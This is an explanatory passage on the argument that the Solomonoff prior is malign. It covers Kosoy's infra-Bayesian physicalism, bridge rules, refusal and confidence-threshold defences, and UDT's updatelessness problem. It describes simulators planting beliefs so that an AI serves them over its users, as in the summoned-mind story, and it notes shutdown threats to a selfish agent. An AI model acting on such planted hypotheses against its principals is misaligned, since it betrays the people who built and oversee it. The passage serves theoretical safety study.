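An AI could also leave malign hypotheses in its prior and refuse to act when they conflict with the others. A commenter on Xu's post proposed an AI that keeps looking for a plan that seems good in every respect, or stops and asks its supervisor. Vanessa Kosoy replied that this resembles a confidence threshold, under which the AI acts only if hypotheses with nearly all the weight support the same decision. An AI that stopped at every tiny conflict would never do anything, but one that ignored hypotheses below a certain weight might ignore the true one, because malign hypotheses can be astronomically more probable than the true one.

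Christiano wrote that such methods fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. That threshold leaves one part in a billion for the true hypothesis. A billion is about 2³⁰, so the methods can work only if the true hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the best malign one. The following figures assume that these two hypotheses are the only ones left.

| Malign hypothesis shorter by | Probability of the true hypothesis |
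|---|---|
| 10 bits | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 bits | About 1 in a million |
| 30 bits | About 1 in a billion |
| 100 bits | About 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 400 bits | About 1 in 10¹²⁰ |

None of the numbers proposed so far shows that the true hypothesis is within 30 bits. Christiano's illustrative lead of 400 bits far exceeds that limit. Xu's guesses for the savings from targeting particular languages and important decisions add up to 30 to 40 bits, which would exceed the limit even if the two hypotheses were otherwise the same length. Kosoy hopes to shrink the gap by removing bridge rules from hypotheses. Christiano agrees that this would take away one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, but doubts that it would be enough.

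A low threshold also causes problems. In the discussion that produced the automaton proposal, the participants considered an AI that asks a human what to do whenever its hypotheses conflict. How often it has to ask depends on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' prior weight to that of the true hypothesis. The critic thought this ratio could easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would be a serious problem for the scheme. The AI might also need that many times more computing power, since an efficient system would normally run only one hypothesis at a time. If many such AIs controlled important systems, they might all stop to ask at the same moment.

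### Whether deleting clever hypotheses makes the agent worse

Christiano argues that even a perfect filter would put an agent at a disadvantage. If the agent's search for good predictions finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than the agent, the agent has used its resources badly, because it could have been reasoning that well itself. Deleting the hypothesis makes matters worse, because the agent has used the same resources but no longer has its best predictor, and it will lose to competitors who keep theirs.

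Kosoy replied that the agent reasons about what kinds of simulators probably exist and infers what they would do without literally running the attacker, much as a person can predict a rival's move without recreating the rival's brain. This doesn't require a hypothesis smarter than the agent, so the agent hasn't wasted anything. Christiano accepted that this would be less pathological but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, because the agent would be reasoning about how other minds reason when it could apply the same lessons directly.

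If Kosoy is right, a filter that deletes programs may not eliminate the agent's belief in simulators. The agent would have reached that belief by its own reasoning, and could reach it again after the filter had deleted the programs.

Christiano thinks that ruling out malign hypotheses requires a decision-theoretic approach. The agent would choose acts by their expected utility, and use induction only to learn how its acts are related to what it values. Malign hypotheses might then dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating its predictions about the things it cares about. But he adds that the agent seems vulnerable again if it defines its utility by applying Solomonoff induction to its experiences, for example to learn what a human wants. The AI that Mu targets would define its utility this way.

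*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) proposes an alternative to learning values directly. The AI would learn what makes reasoning *legitimate*, or trustworthy, and would accept conclusions only as far as they seemed legitimate. For instance, it would not accept the beliefs it expected to hold after manipulating its trainers. The essay mentions malign priors only briefly, as evidence that the choice of programming language in Solomonoff induction can matter. It lists dozens of possible marks of good reasoning, including a prior close to those of humans, and assumes that no simple theory captures them all. The AI and its trainers would have to keep improving its idea of legitimacy together. The essay concedes that ruling out many ways of manipulating people but missing some could easily be catastrophic.

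A commenter on the essay suggested isolating malign reasoning instead of deleting it. One part of an AI could study what hostile minds would do, as long as its conclusions didn't reach parts they might corrupt. In Mu's case, the part that infers human values would never receive the other part's estimate that Mu's teacher is a muman. The designers would still have to ensure that the value-inferring part didn't work this out for itself.

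## A summoned adviser, and hypotheses that describe the world without the observer

An AI that penalises slow programs or waits for its hypotheses to agree still has hypotheses about its own observations. Vanessa Kosoy thinks this makes the AI vulnerable to the simulators, and her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses a story to explain why.

Seven wizards summon a mind of godlike intelligence and beg it to save their world from creatures that are about to break in. The spell gives the mind a strong desire to help whoever summoned it, and it soon understands the world better than the wizards do. But it keeps wondering why it is the summoned mind and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a random clump of water, which the world's laws don't explain. The mind therefore studies which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations would simulate, a subject Kosoy calls *metacosmology*.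 It finds that many civilisations would simulate this world from its point of view to make it conclude that it is in a simulation. It decides that the simulators are its true summoners and prepares to carry out their wishes.

Kosoy draws three conditions for the attack from this story:

1. The agent prefers simple explanations.
2. Its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. Kosoy calls such an agent *cartesian*, because it treats itself as separate from the world.
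3. It can reason well enough to work out metacosmology.

None of these conditions requires the universal prior. Kosoy argues that any powerful agent needs the first, so the attack could also work on agents that use speed priors or neural networks. Relying on an AI to fail the third would be dangerous, because the protection would disappear as the AI became more capable. The remaining option is to make sure the AI fails the second.

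A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any metacosmological argument, and was sure that none could justify stabbing a family member. Kosoy answered that people have done strange things because they believed in heaven and hell. She thinks the argument seems weak only because nobody knows metacosmology yet, and that metacosmology might one day explain the exact value of a physical constant when no other theory could.

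The commenter also asked why an AI with humanlike priors would believe the simulators if Kosoy wouldn't. She replied that the argument's force depends on who considers it. Simulators have an obvious reason to target the summoned mind but no such reason to target a milkmaid, just as Matolcsi's farmer had less reason than the oracle to think he was simulated. An AI could therefore find the argument convincing even if its users found it absurd.

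### What a bridge rule has to describe

Kosoy explains the second condition in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), a podcast interview. Physicists look for simple laws about things like quantum fields. These laws don't directly predict what an agent's camera will record, so a cartesian agent can't use them alone as a hypothesis. It has to add a bridge rule that finds its camera in the universe and translates the fields there into pixels. If the agent can act, the rule must also translate its commands into physical changes.

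Such a rule takes many bits to specify. As in Christiano's version of the argument, simulators can avoid most of those bits by writing their output somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. Kosoy says that if this made their hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the AI would be practically certain it was in a simulation.

Under Solomonoff induction, a bridge rule of 1,000 bits causes at most about 1,000 bits' worth of mistakes, so an agent might learn even a long rule fairly quickly. Kosoy and Appel (2021) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that practical learning methods can be much slower. An agent that must guess a password gets no reward until every digit is right, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the password's length.

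Bridge rules also cause mistakes when there are no simulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel turns black, and then a constant of nature changes. A cartesian agent can describe "every pixel is black" briefly, so this hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it, because the laws of nature would have to refer to one camera.

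### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Kosoy and Appel's alternative is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent represents uncertainty, and "physicalism" to the idea that its hypotheses should describe the whole world, including the agent.

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possibility a single probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead have a set of probability distributions, and it judges each act by its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of a prize is between 20% and 70%. A ticket that pays 100 if there is a prize has a lowest expected value of 20, so the agent would rather have a guaranteed 30. Economists call this lack of a definite probability *Knightian uncertainty*.

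Sets of probability distributions help when the true hypothesis is too complicated for the agent to consider. Kosoy's example is a sequence in which every second digit follows a simple pattern and the others do not. A Bayesian who wrongly assumes that the other digits are uniformly random may fail to learn even the simple pattern. An infra-Bayesian can learn it and remain uncertain about the other digits. An AI reasoning about simulators is in a similar position, because it can't model their universe exactly. Nor can an agent have a complete model of a universe that contains it.

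### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what programs output. Its main parts are as follows.

| Object | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational universe | *y* | A possible list of the outputs of all programs |
| Physical state | *x* | A possible history of the whole universe, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses |
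| Hypothesis | Θ | A joint belief about *y* and *x* |
| Physically manifest facts | *α* | The set of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish from *y* |

The joint belief can link programs to physical events. For example, an agent may not know what number a program will output but believe that this number will appear on a screen. An operation called the *bridge transform* uses such links to infer which programs the universe is running. It takes a belief about *y* and *x* and returns a belief about *y*, *α* and *x*.

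The transform compares how the physical world would look if a program had different outputs. Suppose a lamp would be on with 90% probability if the program output 1, and with 20% probability if it output 0. These probabilities differ by 70 percentage points, so the universe runs the program with at least 70% probability. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program was running.

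This test requires Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. If the agent were certain that 2 + 2 is 4, every possible world would agree with the right answer, and the test would count every world as running the sum. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform treats more or less all programs as always running.

The agent locates itself in the world by applying the test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It asks whether the physical world would look different if its program responded to a red room by raising its left hand instead of its right. If so, the universe is running the program with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

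The true hypothesis therefore no longer needs to describe a camera. The universe it describes only has to run the agent's program on what the agent has observed. The simulators' universe may do this too, but they gain nothing by writing the results somewhere easy to describe. In Christiano's illustration, the 400-bit advantage that the simulators got from an easier channel would disappear.

The change also makes the towel hypothesis much less plausible. A physicalist hypothesis would have to alter the laws of physics for the computations in which this agent sees black. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would add about as many bits as the agent's source code contains.

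Running many copies wouldn't help the simulators either, because the agent considers only whether the universe runs its program on a given history. A physicalist agent would therefore treat 999 simulations of the same experience the same as one, whereas a thirder or Matolcsi's oracle would count them all. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies is well defined. Two servers in separate rooms might count as two copies, but it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors.

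### A version of UDT

Kosoy told Christiano that infra-Bayesian physicalism is "precisely a formalization of UDT", with some added detail about what utility depends on. As in UDT, the agent chooses a whole policy and doesn't explicitly update its beliefs. It evaluates each policy *π* by its worst expected loss:

Loss(*π*) = max over *θ* of Σ *θ*(*y*, *α*) · L(*y*, *α*)

Each *θ* is one way of weighting the possibilities that the agent's transformed beliefs allow, excluding any where its program does not follow *π*. L is the loss in each case, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest total. In the interview, Kosoy says infra-Bayesian agents behave roughly as FDT recommends in problems like Newcomb's.

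L depends on which computations run and what they output. It can't depend directly on physical states, because different hypotheses describe these in different terms. An AI designed to maximise paperclips in the physical world would need a rule for finding them among quantum fields, which would be another bridge rule that simulators could exploit. Kosoy and Appel's paperclip maximiser instead starts from a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and its goal is for the universe to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips.

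For this agent, a simulated paperclip is as good as a physical one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view as computationalism, under which something exists if a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe. The agent could still follow Matolcsi's rule and give little weight to a small simulation because little happens in it, but it couldn't ignore a reward merely because it was simulated.

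Kosoy and Appel also depart from plain UDT in how they treat false memories. If somebody ran the agent's program on a history that never happened, a plain UDT agent would treat the program's response as part of its policy. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent responsible for such copies could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. Their agent takes responsibility for an act only if the universe also runs its program at every earlier step of the history, and the remembered acts are ones it would have taken.

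This could matter to a blackmailer's target. If the blackmailer simulates her reading the letter and gives the simulation her real past, her policy covers the simulation's response, and she has the usual FDT reason to refuse. If the simulation has an invented past, she treats its response as outside her control.

### Why more computation is never worse

Under a strange rule that Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, a physicalist agent can want a program to run but can't want a program not to run. This is because the bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program but can never rule it out, since a closer look at the world might always reveal the program in some finer detail. The agent prepares for the worst case, so if it disliked a program, it would always assume the program was running, whatever it did.

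For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad, even if the copy suffers. So threatening to create suffering copies would not work on this agent, but threatening to switch it off, or to stop running copies it values, still could.

The principle makes the theory a poor model of human values, since people can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest an AI with this flaw might still serve people well in most situations. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they think it would face only those options if something had already gone terribly wrong. They admit they may have overlooked other dangers.

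About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical claim. She had found no new problems but had made little progress on the old ones. Independent checks of the theory are hard to find, and one reviewer declined to assess the post because they found the mathematics too confusing.

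### Whether removing bridge rules is enough

Kosoy and Appel say that without bridge rules, malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. An AI might then be able to protect itself by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree. Kosoy and Appel don't claim to have made the attack impossible.

Christiano accepts that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but he doesn't think it solves the problem, because simulators would still gain from concentrating on important decisions. Xu guesses 30 to 40 bits for this targeting. If that figure carried over to the new theory, removing a 400-bit lead would make waiting until hypotheses agree a borderline approach rather than a hopeless one.

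Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained. She asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true hypothesis couldn't. Christiano didn't answer her question directly.

Her question has some force, given how the theory evaluates hypotheses. Under the universal prior, simulators must divide their output among their targets, so they gain by ignoring unimportant ones. A physicalist hypothesis has no output channel to divide. It passes the test if its universe runs the agent's program on the right history, however many other agents that universe simulates. Removing the bridge rule might therefore remove the gain from being selective. The simulators would still have an advantage if their universe were simpler than the agent's, and nobody has shown that this advantage would be small.

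Kosoy asked whether Christiano's decision-theoretic approach meant refusing acausal bargains, since the attack resembles a bargain between the AI and the simulators. He explained that he meant choosing by expected utility, and she answered that her theory more or less does this already. Christiano then said he might not understand how her agent differed from other agents that choose this way. They didn't settle whether removing bridge rules adds any protection.

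Kosoy also hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same beliefs. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows that people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. It doesn't apply to cartesian agents, because each states its prior from its own point of view. An AI can therefore become convinced that it is simulated while its users, with the same evidence, remain unconvinced. If physicalists had to agree, simulators could persuade the AI only with evidence that should also persuade its users, such as an explanation of a physical constant. This conjecture still lacks a precise statement, and it would cover only users who also reasoned as physicalists.

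A cartesian AI might also discover physicalism by itself. But a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code, and an agent that used the universal prior exactly would have no finite source code, because no computer can calculate that prior. An AI that can experiment with a computer might avoid this problem by running a short version of itself. Kosoy thinks this could help against simulators but might create a new danger. The hypothesis that did the physicalist reasoning would itself be an agent inside the AI. Its goal would be to remain a successful hypothesis, and it might not share the AI's values.

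### Training an AI to avoid such reasoning

The commenter who doubted metacosmology also doubted that programmers could control an AI's hypotheses precisely enough to remove bridge rules. People's genes don't seem to contain a theory of bridge rules, so any such rules people have probably emerge from learning. Kosoy replied that programmers do control which hypotheses an AI can use, because they write code that works well for some hypotheses and not for others.

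The commenter proposed training the AI to recognise when an argument about why it is this observer was making it revise its whole picture of the world, and to find such thoughts unpleasant. If it also had a good reason to continue, such as a task that required some philosophy, it would stop and ask its supervisors, and their answers would refine its idea of what to avoid. The commenter conceded that this might not be good enough for a superintelligence, but thought it might be safe enough for an earlier AI that helped people build one.

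Kosoy could imagine using something like this, which she called "antitraining", but said it wouldn't be trivial. The commenter's AI would be able to work out metacosmology but would prefer not to, unlike an AI that lacks the ability. Its protection would depend on recognising the forbidden reasoning in every form, even when it starts with an ordinary scientific question, such as why a physical constant has the value it does.

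## An agent that refuses to act on beliefs it thinks were planted

Kosoy's "antitraining" would stop an AI from reasoning its way to the simulators. An agent might instead complete that reasoning, accept that simulators have probably shaped its beliefs, and still not do what they want. It would treat a planted belief as an FDT agent treats the blackmailer's letter, which the agent defies because people who defy such letters seldom get them. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy writes that people who study metacosmology would similarly need to commit in advance not to accept blackmail from potential simulators. She also mentions an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses from an AI's thinking, but she suspects it would be very difficult to engineer.

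### Refusing so that nobody plants the belief

In 2025, a commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposed that an agent refuse to act on beliefs it thinks were planted. The commenter thought malign priors are much more a problem of decision theory than of belief. Simulators will try to invade an agent's prior if and only if the agent would act on the result, so an agent that wouldn't has little to fear. The commenter found it plausible that CDT and EDT agents would be in trouble, but suspected that the cause is combining the universal prior with a bad decision theory.

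A critic argued that changing the decision theory won't help if the theory gets its model of the situation from a prior that simulators control.

The proposer replied that an agent's model of the world includes a rough model of herself, which affects the worlds she expects to find herself in. An FDT agent who faces Newcomb's predictor hasn't seen the prediction, but she knows she would take only one box, so she thinks it very unlikely that the predictor expects her to take both. An agent who knows that she would refuse the simulators can similarly infer that they probably left her alone.

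The proposer then tried to write this down. Let O be everything the agent has observed, R the real world, and S a world in which simulators reproduce all her observations in order to influence her. She has a malign prior if

P(R | O) < P(S | O)

The simulators will reproduce her observations only if they expect this to influence her, so the probability of S also depends on how she would respond. If she would take the simulation into account, S is as probable as it can be. If she would ignore it, the simulators have no reason to create S, and the inequality reverses:

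P(S | O, she ignores it) = 0 < P(R | O, she ignores it)

The zero assumes that the simulators never copy a refuser by mistake. Suppose S has 999 times the weight of R for an agent who would obey, and the simulators mistakenly copy one refuser in ten. S then keeps a tenth of its weight, and a refuser should still be about 99% confident that she is a copy. R is more probable than S only if the simulators copy fewer than one refuser in 999. With the 400-bit lead in Christiano's illustration, they would have to copy fewer than one in 10¹²⁰.

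An agent determined to refuse can do so whatever this probability is. But copies that exist by mistake still suffer any penalty for disobedience, so the simulators' error rate affects whether refusing is a good policy.

### When refusal deters simulators

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers what would happen if everyone refused to act on the universal prior. The way people reason is some evidence of how civilisations in other universes reason. If people conclude that the prior is too malign to use, those civilisations may conclude the same. If nobody bases decisions on the prior, nobody gains by steering it, and the attacks stop.

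Xu notes that this symmetry breaks if some civilisations don't realise that the prior is malign, or can't coordinate to avoid it. A civilisation with enormous computing power might start basing decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody thought of it, before anyone noticed the danger.

The symmetry argument also gives a CDT agent no reason to refuse, because she believes her refusal has no effect on what other civilisations choose. Even among agents who accept the argument, the result may be unstable. Once the attacks stop, the prior becomes a good predictor again, so anyone who goes back to using it gains an advantage. If enough agents do so, steering the prior becomes worthwhile again.

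How many targets must comply to make simulation worthwhile depends on the resources it takes. Suppose that simulating a target uses 1 unit of resources, that a compliant target yields 1,000 units, and that a refuser yields nothing. If the simulators can't tell the two apart, their average net gain per simulated target is 1,000 times the share of targets that comply, minus 1.

| Share of targets who comply | Simulators' average gain per target |
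|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 99 |
| 50% | 499 |

The attacker gains on average if more than 0.1% of targets comply, so preventing the attack would require more than 99.9% to refuse. One agent's refusal has little effect. If 10,000 out of a million targets comply and one of them starts refusing, the attacker's average gain falls from 9 to 8.999.

A cost of 1 may also be too high, since Matolcsi expects simulating a lone oracle to take very little compute. At a cost of 0.001, the attack would be worthwhile whenever more than one target in a million complied.

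A single refuser therefore deters only simulators who can recognise her. Suppose the simulators have a test that is equally accurate for compliant targets and refusers. They will spare a target whom the test marks as a refuser only if the chance that she would comply is below 0.1%. The test has to be more accurate when compliance is more common.

| Share of targets who comply | Accuracy above which simulators spare apparent refusers |
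|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

If 10% of targets comply and the test is right 95% of the time, about 0.6% of the apparent refusers would comply. Simulating an apparent refuser gains about 5 on average, so a real refuser's policy does not protect her.

Simulators might learn a target's policy in several ways. Another commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that they could live in the future of the target's universe and reuse the records of what she fed into her predictor. The same commenter thought that simulators could choose which civilisations to attack and judge how clever each one was, for instance from its internet. They might use far fewer resources on a civilisation that seemed easy to outwit.

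Accurate knowledge of this kind protects targets who refuse but exposes those who comply. If only 0.05% of targets comply, simulators who can't tell them apart lose an average of 0.5 per target and give up. Simulators with a free, perfect test can simulate only the compliant targets and gain 999 from each, so they would stop only if every target refused.

### A planted belief looks like any other belief

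The critic's main objection was that an agent with malign hypotheses sees them simply as beliefs about the world, not as malign. Deciding that her beliefs are "out to get you" doesn't let her act independently of them, because that suspicion is itself a belief from the same source.

The proposer imagined an agent going about her daily life who starts to wonder whether an evil demon is simulating her and will inflict an enormous loss unless she does what it wants. The critic suggested an example without a demon or simulation. In it, the agent's model of the world, whose workings she can't inspect, suddenly predicts that most of the available acts lead to an enormous loss.

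In the proposer's example, the agent faces a threat. She knows who is making it and what they want, so she can adopt a policy of refusing and expect simulators to take that policy into account. In the critic's example, she faces a deception, which doesn't require her to know that the simulators exist. If simulators found that she always defied demons, they could plant a false forecast instead of showing her demons.

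To defeat deceptions as well, she would have to ignore some forecasts that look ordinary. Suppose she considers ignoring every forecast that all acts but one lead to disaster. She loses 5,000 if she follows a planted forecast and 10,000 if she ignores a genuine one, so ignoring them all is better only if simulators planted more than two thirds of them. She has to estimate that share using the same model that produced the forecasts, and simulators who control the model can make the share look small.

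Her designers might be able to estimate it for her, because simulators have less reason to target them, just as they have less reason to target Kosoy's milkmaid than the summoned mind. But the designers would then have to trust their own estimate over a more capable AI's.

The two commenters also disagreed about whether the formula meant anything. The critic took a logical counterfactual to mean changing some fact in a model of the world and working out the consequences, but couldn't tell which fact the proposer wanted to change. The proposer admitted that nobody had formalised logical counterfactuals and declined to attempt it in a forum comment.

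At least two facts would fit the proposer's description. The first is what the agent's decision procedure outputs when she faces the simulators' demand. An FDT agent normally imagines changing this output, but that helps only if she can recognise the demand. The second is whether her model of the world includes the simulators. Changing that would amount to filtering her prior, which requires a way to pick out the hypotheses to remove.

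*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the underlying difficulty with two imaginary agents. Alexei is separate from his universe, so he can poke it and see what happens. Emmy is part of hers, so when she acts, the universe is "poking itself". It is then unclear how to formalise the idea that she chooses.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a partial answer. It claims that someone could "Dutch-book" any agent whose expectations about what would happen *if* she did something differ from her expectations *given* that she does it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she would accept even though together they are certain to lose her money. If this is right, the two kinds of expectation should be equal.

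The proposer's formula would then need no special operation. The agent could estimate the probability that she is simulated, given that she refuses. But her estimate would still depend on her prior. If simulators under a malign hypothesis copy refusers as readily as anyone else, her refusal is no evidence against that hypothesis.

A third participant accepted that an agent that combined CDT with a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction would have problems, because CDT does, but wasn't sure the problems would be serious. This participant suggested a few simple patches, such as encrypting the agent's thoughts and giving it pain sensors, and wouldn't want to hand such an agent control of the future, but didn't expect it to fail soon.

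### Real evidence of a simulation

Some evidence that an agent is in a simulation might be genuine. Kosoy asked Christiano whether, if metacosmology did explain the value of a physical constant, it would be completely rational for an AI to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators. Christiano replied on other points but did not answer this question.

An agent could accept this explanation and still refuse demands from simulators. But if she refused ever to act on the belief that she is simulated, she would also ignore useful warnings. Suppose she is rightly 99% confident that researchers are simulating her world for reasons unrelated to her choices, and that their computer will crash if she runs a certain huge calculation. She loses 10 if she skips the calculation and 1,000 if the computer crashes. By ignoring the belief, she accepts an expected loss of 990 to avoid losing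 10.

These researchers are like Samin's boulder that rolled down the hill by itself. They don't want anything from her, so refusing to take them into account deters nobody. If somebody had designed the computer to crash in order to stop her, she might have a reason to run the calculation anyway. She therefore needs to know why the simulation exists, and simulators have an obvious motive to mislead her about that.

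She might also turn down a fair bargain. The commenter who warned Wyeth about bad acausal deals thought that if the universal prior were correct, a civilisation that simulated the agent would "be simply offering it an acausal trade deal". That civilisation's universe really would matter more than hers, so she could rationally accept. But if her prior gives that universe too much weight, the same offer is a scam, because she trades her whole universe for a small share of theirs. Refusing is right only if her prior is wrong, and she can't use the prior to check this because she calculates the same expected gain either way.

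### Choosing by consequences

In Christiano's decision-theoretic approach, an agent chooses by expected utility and uses induction only as a tool. This approach doesn't require her to recognise planted beliefs. The definition of her utility still includes something like the universal prior, but no longer refers to her particular experiences.

His example of a 400-bit lead shows why this could matter. The lead makes the malign hypothesis 2⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as the true one when the agent predicts what she will see next, and all of it comes from the rule that locates her observations.

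Suppose she instead cares about the good in every possible universe and gives simpler universes more weight. The good in a universe doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to find her camera there, so the 400-bit lead disappears. If her choice changes the value of her own universe by 1,000 and that of the simulators' universe by 1, the effect on her own universe determines her choice.

| | Her universe | Simulators' universe |
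|---|---|---|
| Relative weight when she predicts her next observation | 1 | 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Relative weight when she compares outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Difference her choice makes | 1,000 | 1 |

She would still bet on seeing whatever the simulators planned to show her. But if she based her choice on that prediction, she would give up 1,000 to gain 1.

Comparing consequences also counters the advantage that simulators get from concentrating on important decisions. The agent now accounts for influence herself, because a universe where her choice changes nothing doesn't affect the comparison.

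Christiano suggested that any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences would be fine. Kosoy asked why, and said that this was "sort of true" if Christiano meant UDT. An agent who first updates on her observations might ask which universe she is in, and the 400 bits would then affect her answer again. She would multiply the 1 at stake in the simulators' universe by 2⁴⁰⁰, which would far outweigh the 1,000 at stake in her own. A UDT agent avoids this by comparing policies using its prior, without updating first.

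The approach still wouldn't help an AI that learns its values by watching a teacher. Simulators would also keep any advantage they get from living in a simpler universe. If their universe took 50 fewer bits to describe than the agent's, it would have about 10¹⁵ times the weight. The agent would then give up 1,000 in her own universe for a gain of about one trillionth in theirs.

### The prior that an updateless agent keeps

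*Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, a forum post from July 2025, treats this willingness to sacrifice one's own universe as a fault in UDT. It describes updatelessness as a form of acausal bargaining in which the agent accepts a loss in this universe for a benefit in another that may not exist. In the standard picture, the agent judges its policies by something like the universal prior, so it may have to accept such losses for the sake of a vast number of universes. The post concludes that UDT is "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior".

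Suppose an agent's prior gives universe A a probability of 10% and universe B 90%, and its observations then show conclusively that it is in A. An agent who updates will make no sacrifice for B. A UDT agent will give up 100 units of utility in A whenever this brings more than about 11 in B, because 0.9 × 11.2 is greater than 0.1 × 100. It will do the same after a million further observations of A. Further observations at least correct the mistakes of Solomonoff induction, but the prior a UDT agent uses to judge its policies "never washes out".

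Defenders of UDT argue for building agents to be updateless from the start. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10. Before the flip, a policy of turning down the $10 has an expected value of $500, compared with $5 for a policy of taking it. An agent that foresees such problems will want to make itself updateless, so its designers might as well build it that way.

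The post replies that the agent has a reason to stop updating only for *future* decisions. If it already knows that the coin landed tails when it first hears of the offer, taking the $10 seems best. Otherwise, the predictor might keep coming back to demand another $10 for the same toss. An agent that is updateless from the moment it starts running ignores even what its designers already knew about their universe.

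Such an agent would probably fail to become powerful, according to the post, because rivals that learned about their actual surroundings would do better. If it did succeed, it would spend the resources of its designers' universe on imaginary universes. Designers who followed UDT themselves would have the same problem unless their prior nearly matched the agent's, and probably no single prior is objectively correct, according to the post.

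The post recommends that agents keep updating at least until they know more than people do. Designers could prevent an agent from changing its own code until it is roughly as intelligent as they are. They could also give it a prior that makes it cautious about such changes, or build it to trust only its designers to make them. People who want to follow UDT should start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they adopt it. The post suggests that they have lost almost nothing by waiting, since real life contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems.

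Starting from recent beliefs would free an agent from its obligations to universes that its observations have ruled out, but not from a malign hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly so far.

The delay also weakens the case for refusal. An agent who adopted UDT only after becoming certain that simulators had copied it would be like someone who hears of the predictor's offer after seeing tails. It would take the copies as given, so it couldn't refuse in order to prevent them. An agent who adopted UDT earlier could still refuse for that reason, but it would keep making sacrifices for the sake of other universes even after learning that they were not its own.
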